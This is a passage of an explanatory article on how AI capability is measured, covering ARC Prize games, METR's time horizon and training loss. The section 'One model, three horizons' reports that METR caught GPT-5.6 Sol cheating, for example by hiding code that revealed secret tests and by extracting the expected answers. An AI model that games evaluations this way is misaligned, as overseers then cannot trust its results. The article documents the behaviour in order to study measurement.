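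ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Calculations like these don't count as moves, and the human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of Astra and its software.

### More efficient than the reference player

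With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the reference player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score of 98.6% reflects little of that lead because scores are capped at 1.15 for each level and 100% for each game. Without the level cap, a level on which Astra used 51.7% fewer moves would score about 4.3 (1 ÷ 0.483²). With the caps, an AI that needed only half as many moves as Astra would get almost the same total.

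The forum user momom2 complains that the test is almost pass-or-fail, because any play below the human reference lowers the score and any play above it doesn't show. The cap can also hide play below the reference. An AI that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game can use 19% more moves than the reference player on the last level and still get 100%. So ARC Prize's statement that 100% means matching the reference on every level is not strictly true under the new rules.

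ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. The differences between models' scores therefore probably depend more on how many levels they complete than on how efficiently they complete them. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. It still thinks counting moves is worthwhile, and it is right, because the counts show how much experience a system needed. But for a system as efficient as Astra, the counts are more informative than the capped score.

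Move counts also leave out cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's testing policy now limits a run to $10,000, and all 12 of Astra's runs in the table cost more.

### Why this doesn't prove general intelligence

In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model.

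ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result, whereas the real world is far more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. In April, it cited the gap between people and AI on these games as evidence that AGI had not arrived. The two positions are compatible because an AI that can't learn games ordinary people can learn lacks something people have, but learning them doesn't show that it can learn everything else.

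A high score may also come from training on many similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on those puzzles, the model used their colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra reports nothing similar.

One way to look for such training is to compare a model's scores on the public and semi-private games, but ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The technical report says the private games are much harder, while the testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. This makes it hard to know what score gap to expect from a model without special training.

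The April scoring rules still applied in late November 2026. Astra's score with the Provider Adapter is close to the maximum, and ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

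## METR's time horizon: human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon also uses people to set the scale, but it counts hours of skilled work instead of moves in a game. A model with a time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. METR doesn't count the model's working time, which may be only minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR has plotted it for one new model after another, in what *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls "the most famous chart in AI".

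### From a stopwatch to a curve

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. People take about 3 seconds to identify which of four files is a shell script (a small program for the command line), 9 minutes to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 8 hours to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster. The longest task takes 30 hours. A program scores every attempt.

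METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the length is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, success meant reaching a threshold that stood for human performance. Kwa and colleagues then fitted this curve to each model's results:

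chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how much the chance of success changes each time the length doubles. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the part in brackets is zero and the chance is 50%. The method resembles item response theory, except that it bases a task's difficulty on the human times instead of the models' results.

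For a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 8 minutes | 95% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. The real models had 80% horizons that were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

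The best models' horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over that period, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The case for hours

Many people roughly know what a programmer can do in an afternoon, even if a benchmark score means nothing to them. Hours can also be used to measure both GPT-2 and o3, whereas an ordinary benchmark would be far too hard for one or far too easy for the other. Kwa and colleagues add that some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, consist of problems chosen because the models of the time failed them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises the time horizon as a common unit for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend as a sign that the time horizon measures something real.

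The "half-life" in that title suggests why longer tasks might be harder for AI. If an AI were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate would halve every time the task grew by a certain fixed length, just as radioactivity halves over a fixed period. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found are shorter than this rule predicts, which means that success falls more gradually with length. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

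The unit is also convenient for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and found that it reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours), roughly the time after which a new employee starts to be useful, in about mid-2029. They point out that even a tenfold error in the horizons would not change the general picture. Such an error equals about 3.3 doublings of 207 days each, which would move the date by less than two years.

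### Whose hours?

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers'. By this comparison, a 4-hour horizon corresponds to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's time.

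METR accepts this. Kwa and colleagues write that a time horizon is always relative to a type of work, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people timed. Their unit is the working time of someone who knows the field but is new to the project. That comparison is sensible for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but poor for one whose own engineers would do the job. The choice of whom to time doesn't affect the doubling time, because dividing every horizon by the same number leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

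People also failed many of the tasks. On the two sets of longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. METR uses only the times from successful attempts, so if two people each finish a task in 3 hours and two others give up after 8, METR records its length as 3 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post that reanalyses METR's data, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

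The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a chart built on it ignores reliability, the main weakness of current AI. He is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can be trusted with 16-hour jobs unchecked. But the skilled people in METR's study didn't succeed close to 100% of the time either. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which doubled every 204 days in the original study, almost exactly as fast as the 50% ones. Marcus acknowledges that the 80% chart has the same general shape.

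Where nobody obtained a usable time for a task, researchers estimated its length. They did this for 21 tasks in the original study. In the later set of 228 tasks, 29% of the lengths come from an expert's judgement, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Even the measured lengths typically come from about four attempts.

ErnestScribbler tested how much this uncertainty matters. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported 12 hours could be 5 or 28. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all of the code for this reanalysis, so it is worth checking, but Kwa and colleagues also trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

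An error does affect the doubling time if it is larger for short tasks than for long ones. Suppose estimates are right for 4-hour tasks but four times too low for 15-minute tasks. Progress from 15 minutes to 4 hours is four doublings, but it would be measured as six, from under 4 minutes to 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues think something like this happened when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, where engineers had estimated the times. The horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024 onwards.

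The opposite error is also possible if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR did this and has asked METR for the data.

### Tidy tasks, and what machines find hard

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and a program can check the result. Lee points out that in much of people's work, one task depends on another, colleagues have to agree on what needs doing, and they may still disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Marcus adds that the chart covers only software. A 16-hour horizon on programming tasks doesn't mean the model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

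To test the first objection, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel and whether the surroundings change while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau in either. This answers the objection well for the trend within METR's collection, but less well for work in general, because even the messiest of these tasks was scored automatically.

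Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined whether human time tracks difficulty for machines. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

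Within the flat stretch, a slight improvement in a model can therefore multiply its horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. So human time is a fairly good guide to machine difficulty in this collection of tasks, but a jump of a given size reflects less improvement if it falls between 2 and 30 minutes.

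### Exponential or straight?

Lee lists the horizons of some well-known models. The last column shows how many times the horizon has doubled since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 8.5 |
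| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 10.5 |

The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is three times as large as all the progress before it when measured in hours, but less than a fifth of the total when measured in doublings. A chart of the hours curves sharply upwards, while a chart of the doublings is much closer to a straight line.

Lewis argues that this is also the main difference between METR's chart and Epoch's index. He calls the two essentially the same picture on a transformed axis, because their formulas have the same structure. Epoch's expected score depends on capability minus difficulty, and METR's chance of success depends on the logarithm of the horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. If we call the first logarithm "capability" and the second "difficulty", the formulas are the same, and a steady rise in capability becomes exponential growth in the horizon.

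If ten tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512, each additional task a model learns to do raises its score by one and doubles its horizon. Lewis finds roughly the same pattern in the horizons METR reports, where equal gains in total score multiply the horizon by equal factors. He thinks the exponential shape probably comes from how human working times rise with difficulty.

The two measures also imply nearly the same rate of progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that 5 points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. METR's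 own estimate for the period since 2023 is 131 days.

Both pictures are accurate about what they plot. An hour is a unit with a true zero, so "the horizon doubled" is a meaningful statement about the length of tasks, and someone who wants to know when AI will manage month-long projects needs the horizon in hours. But this doesn't mean that capability doubled. A programmer who can finish jobs that take her colleagues eight hours isn't eight times as able as one who can only finish one-hour jobs. Lewis notes that if capability did grow in proportion to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

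The possibility of an infinite horizon is another reason not to treat hours as a measure of capability. Kwa and colleagues mention that a future general AI could have an infinite horizon if it succeeded more than half of the time on tasks of any length. A small improvement could therefore turn a finite horizon into an infinite one, for example if the success rate on very long tasks levelled off at 51% instead of 49%.

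Whether progress has sped up is a separate question, because a change of pace would bend the line on either chart. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and cites Epoch's index as confirmation. Lewis objects that the two measures may agree because they share a flaw, since researchers chose the tasks for both to suit the models available at the time.

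The choice of tasks affects the result. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, and new testing software, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Most horizons stayed within their old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't explain away the acceleration, though. By Lee's figures, the horizon took about 6 months to double between GPT-4 and o1, when models were mostly crossing that easy stretch, and 3 to 4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6, when they had left it and further gains were harder. The exact pace is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show the limit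 of its ability. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has stressed that such measurements are very noisy. But even a horizon of 5 hours would mean a doubling every 5 months or so since o1.

### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to judge the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

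METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it left them out or accepted them.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress.

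Such gaps come from how cheating is scored. For example, a model might attempt a task eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 25% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 75% if they count as successes. Differences like this on a few long tasks can move the whole curve, because those tasks determine where it crosses 50%. Excluding the cheats also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval for that version reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

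The right way to score cheating depends on what is being measured. Counting it as failure suits a measure of what the model delivers, because a program that only appears to work is useless to a customer. But this can understate what the model is able to do, since it might have solved the task honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software skill, although finding loopholes takes skill too. METR adds that its own prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

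METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but it means Sol's result can't be used as evidence about the trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

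### METR's update of November 2026

METR's original series of horizons ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, whose time horizon was around 16 hours. By then, the best models could do most of the tasks. METR says on its horizons page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update covers public models and the skills that matter for AI research. It models time horizons and an index called MCI, and includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially once a collection of tasks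 grows to include longer ones.

The new collection includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, because timing people on them would take so long. If four people each spent a working month on one task, timing it would take 668 hours. Ten such tasks would take over two and a half times as many hours as all the timing in the original study, and many of the attempts would probably fail. As models improve, the unit depends more on people's guesses about how long the work would take.

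The models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which is straightforward if a program can check a proof or run code. It is much harder if nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good, as with choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

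The judgement tasks answer the complaint about tidy tasks better than the messiness ratings did, because they include work that no program can score. But a result of zero useful evaluations is a floor effect. It shows that current models can't do this work to METR's standard, but not how close they are or whether they are improving, and nobody can fit a time horizon when every attempt fails. It also doesn't show how much of the measured progress carries over to research as a whole. For instance, METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks.

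### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam tested the time horizon against data on how AI performs on research tasks at Google and OpenAI. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the AI's tools.

He then used Epoch's index to project the current 80% horizon on METR's tasks. The projections are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or between 6 and 9 hours. He concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work and that the gap is widening.

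OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 78% of METR's tasks in the middle of that range.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI gives success rates for two ranges of task length, and we can draw METR's curve through those rates at the middle of each range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

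| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough because any two points fit the curve perfectly and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes. In the table, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months. Naam's finding that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than on the benchmark therefore holds at 80% success but mostly disappears at 50%.

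The gap between the levels also shrinks at 50%. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, it is 14 to 18 times the 133 minutes in the table. METR had found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know the code. OpenAI's estimates of task length probably assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, so the choice of human could account for most or all of this gap. Naam considers this explanation but puts the effect at about tenfold at most, which is too small to explain a gap of 33 or 41 times.

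The difference that remains at 80% probably comes from how varied real work is. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If agents do badly at some kinds of work regardless of length, shortening the tasks doesn't help much, and the overall success rate reaches 80% only for very short tasks. Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect, because some of the supposedly short tasks are really long. Impossible tasks also shorten the 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope from the October data, that reduces the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length, which is why Naam's adjustment matters.

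The trend inside the company is also uncertain because staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, a warning from OpenAI reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The agents have improved more than the table shows if staff now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and less if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. METR's measure doesn't have this problem because its tasks are fixed.

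For someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, 80% is the more relevant standard, and arguably still too low. Researchers who check the results can find an agent very useful even if it fails half the time. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, the median was 40%.

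## Training loss as a measure of capability

Unlike the measures described so far, training loss doesn't require a set of tasks or a way to score the answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Its loss is the average error of these predictions. Some researchers use loss as a measure of capability because a model that predicts text better has probably learned more about whatever the text describes.

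### From probabilities to loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the model gave a probability of p to the token that actually comes next, the loss at that point is −ln(p), measured in nats.

Suppose the next token is "Paris". A model that gave it a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 nats on that token. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.61. The average over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2 nats has a perplexity of 7.4, so it is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 7.4 equally likely tokens each time.

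Loss also determines how far a model can compress a text. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that a standard technique can use a model's predictions to compress text losslessly, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The average code length is the model's loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Unpacking the text also requires the model, but its size hardly matters if there is enough text. Several researchers, including Hutter, who helped define universal intelligence, have long linked compression with intelligence.

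Loss has equal units and a true zero, at which a model would be certain of every token and always right. Lewis compares it with reaction time in people, which also has real units but is only related to intelligence. Halving a model's loss doesn't make it twice as capable, just as reacting twice as fast as someone else doesn't make a person twice as intelligent.

### Cheap, smooth and predictable

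Nobody has to write questions or grade answers to measure loss, because the correct answers are already in the text. Huang and colleagues add that researchers can keep switching to newly published text, which reduces the risk that a model has seen it in training.

Loss also registers small improvements. If a model raises the probability of a right answer from 1% to 10%, its loss on that answer halves, from 4.6 to 2.3 nats. A benchmark that scores only the model's first choice may show no change.

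Researchers can also predict loss from the amount of computing power used in training. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from this formula:

L = E + λ × C^(−η)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because writers make choices that nobody can foresee. Researchers estimate E, λ and η from small models. If E is 1.7 nats, η is 0.1 and a model has a loss of 2.7 nats, ten times the compute would reduce the loss to 2.49, and another tenfold increase would reduce it to 2.33. The second step reduces the loss by less than the first, so the formula predicts a flattening loss curve, which doesn't mean that the models' abilities are levelling off.

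Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models ranging from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the small ones to accurately predict the loss of a model that took 300 times as much compute to train. Developers use forecasts like this to choose a design before they pay for a large training run.

The forecasts require careful work, however. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. They saw no pattern with 4 combinations of settings for each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

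### Tokens of different sizes

Models use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens. Some tokenisers produce longer tokens than others, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. To compare models fairly, we have to divide the total loss by the amount of text it covers, which can be measured in bytes. A byte of plain English text is one character.

| Model | Loss per token | Bytes per token | Perplexity per token | Bits per byte |
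|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 nats | 4 | 7.4 | 0.72 |
| B | 2.4 nats | 5 | 11.0 | 0.69 |

Model A's loss is 2.0 ÷ 4 = 0.5 nats per byte, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts this to 0.72 bits per byte. Model B has a higher loss and a much higher perplexity per token, but it predicts the text slightly better. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) expresses a similar measure, bits per character, as the product of two factors, one for the model's loss and one for its tokeniser.

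The models also have to predict the same text from the same amount of preceding text. Huang and colleagues limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context, because more context makes text easier to predict.

### The case for loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether models that predict text equally well also do equally well on other tasks. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. At many points during training, they measured each model's loss and gave it 12 sets of downstream tasks, from trivia to maths problems. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size, so a small model after long training was about as good as a large one after short training. The researchers then trained 28 smaller models from scratch and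 found the same pattern.

Huang and colleagues compared 31 models from different organisations, with different tokenisers and training texts. They measured each model's loss, in bits per character, on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared it with the model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95, so loss accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in average scores. Equal drops in loss went with roughly equal gains in average score.

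Gadre and colleagues used their smaller models to predict a larger model's average error on 17 benchmarks to within 1 percentage point. The larger model took 20 times as much compute to train. Their formula is a curve on which each further drop in loss reduces the error by more than the last. Over a short range, this curve looks much like Huang and colleagues' straight line. In both studies, loss predicts benchmark scores rather than ability itself.

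### Where the link breaks

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 benchmarks and kept the 17 on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 points or more. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

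These results are consistent with the earlier forecast. An average over 17 benchmarks can be predictable even if some of the individual scores aren't, because their deviations partly cancel out. Leaving out the benchmarks on which small models were near chance also removes many of those that are hard to predict. But the average isn't a reliable guide to how well a model will do on one particular task.

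The details of a test can also affect how closely results track loss. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gadre and colleagues' results rose and fell as loss decreased, while another team's results followed a clean trend. The two teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

Two models with the same loss can still differ in capability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models outperformed smaller ones with equal loss on downstream tasks, and that models kept improving with more training after their loss had stopped falling. Du and colleagues found no such effect of size. One likely reason is that the 2022 differences appeared mainly when loss was close to its minimum, whereas Du and colleagues' models still had a lot left to learn from their training text, as is usual in pretraining.

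### The training text matters most

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 model snapshots to study what determines how loss on general text relates to performance on tasks. It measured performance by the loss on the correct answers to test questions, not by the share of questions a model got right. Changing the training text had a large effect on the relationship. Changing the model's size or training settings had almost none, and switching between two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, had little.

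The table shows their results for three Mamba models of the same size after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for their educational value, the Pile combines text from many kinds of sources, and C4 is cleaned-up web text.

| Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers | MMLU answers only | HellaSwag answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
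| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 are almost equally good at predicting general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model is much better at predicting test answers. Two thirds of its advantage comes from MMLU, a broad exam on which training on educational pages helps. The C4 model is slightly ahead on HellaSwag, a test of predicting what happens next in an everyday scene.

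The Pile model has the lowest loss on general text, but that result depends on which texts count as general. The loss is averaged over five collections, including the Pile, which gives this model a large advantage because it was trained on it. Without the Pile, the FineWeb-Edu model has a lower loss than the Pile model (3.53 versus 3.57). If we also leave out the FineWeb-Edu collection, the Pile model again has the lower loss, by about 0.08.

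Lourie and colleagues found the same problem when they compared training texts. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. Choosing a text for measuring loss is therefore much like choosing the benchmarks for a composite index.

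### When loss tracks capability

Much of this evidence fits together if loss tracks capability among models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence. Lourie and colleagues take it from Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results and assume it, so their paper isn't independent evidence for it. The correspondence means that models with the same loss have the same abilities, not that abilities improve steadily as loss falls. Two models with equal loss could both be at chance on a task, and two with slightly lower loss could both be good at it. So the correspondence can hold even if only 39% of tasks improve predictably.

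There are probably exceptions besides the near-minimal losses in the 2022 paper. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention a method that gradually adds layers to a model during training and changes how its perplexity translates into accuracy.

The correspondence between loss and capability is useful to a developer comparing two designs on the same data. It is much less useful for comparing models from different companies, which train on different and mostly secret text. Huang and colleagues did find a high correlation across models from many organisations, but they measured loss on text that matched each group of benchmarks, such as computer code for coding tests. They also excluded models trained further after pretraining, and the models of that period had probably learned from broadly similar web pages.

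In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families, all further trained to reason through problems, by their loss on general web text. They compared this ranking with the models' scores on six difficult benchmarks of maths, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. If the results followed a bell curve, loss would put two randomly chosen models in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

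Patel and colleagues instead showed each model worked solutions to the benchmark problems and recorded how it predicted them. For example, they checked how often the model's top prediction matched the solution on rare tokens. A combination of 80 such measures reached a correlation of 0.81, or about 81% of pairs in the right order. The comparison favours the combination somewhat, because they fitted it to scores on four of the benchmarks before testing it on the other two. The best single measure chosen this way still reached 0.54. The choice of text isn't enough by itself, since a weighted version of loss on worked solutions reached only 0.33.

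### What an average hides

Loss is averaged over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose the results of calculations make up 1% of the tokens, and a model gets much better at arithmetic. If its loss on those tokens drops by 2 nats, its average loss drops by only 0.02. But a drop of 2 nats multiplies the probability of the right token by 7.4. If that probability was 10%, it rises to 74%, and a model that usually failed now usually succeeds.

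Another model could get the same 0.02 reduction by making every token about 2% more probable, perhaps because it has learned more about punctuation and common phrases. The two models would have the same loss, but only one could do arithmetic. A difference of 0.02 is also easy to overlook. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Llama and Mamba models trained on the same FineWeb-Edu text differed by 0.05 in their loss on general text.

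We can avoid some of this by measuring loss only on text that requires the skill, as Huang and colleagues did for code. But then someone has to decide which skills matter and find suitable text, which removes part of the advantage loss has over benchmarks.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Abilities may not grow smoothly even if loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper calls these abilities emergent.

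In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right is the same and errors are independent, steady progress on the tokens looks like this:

| Loss per token | Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
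|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
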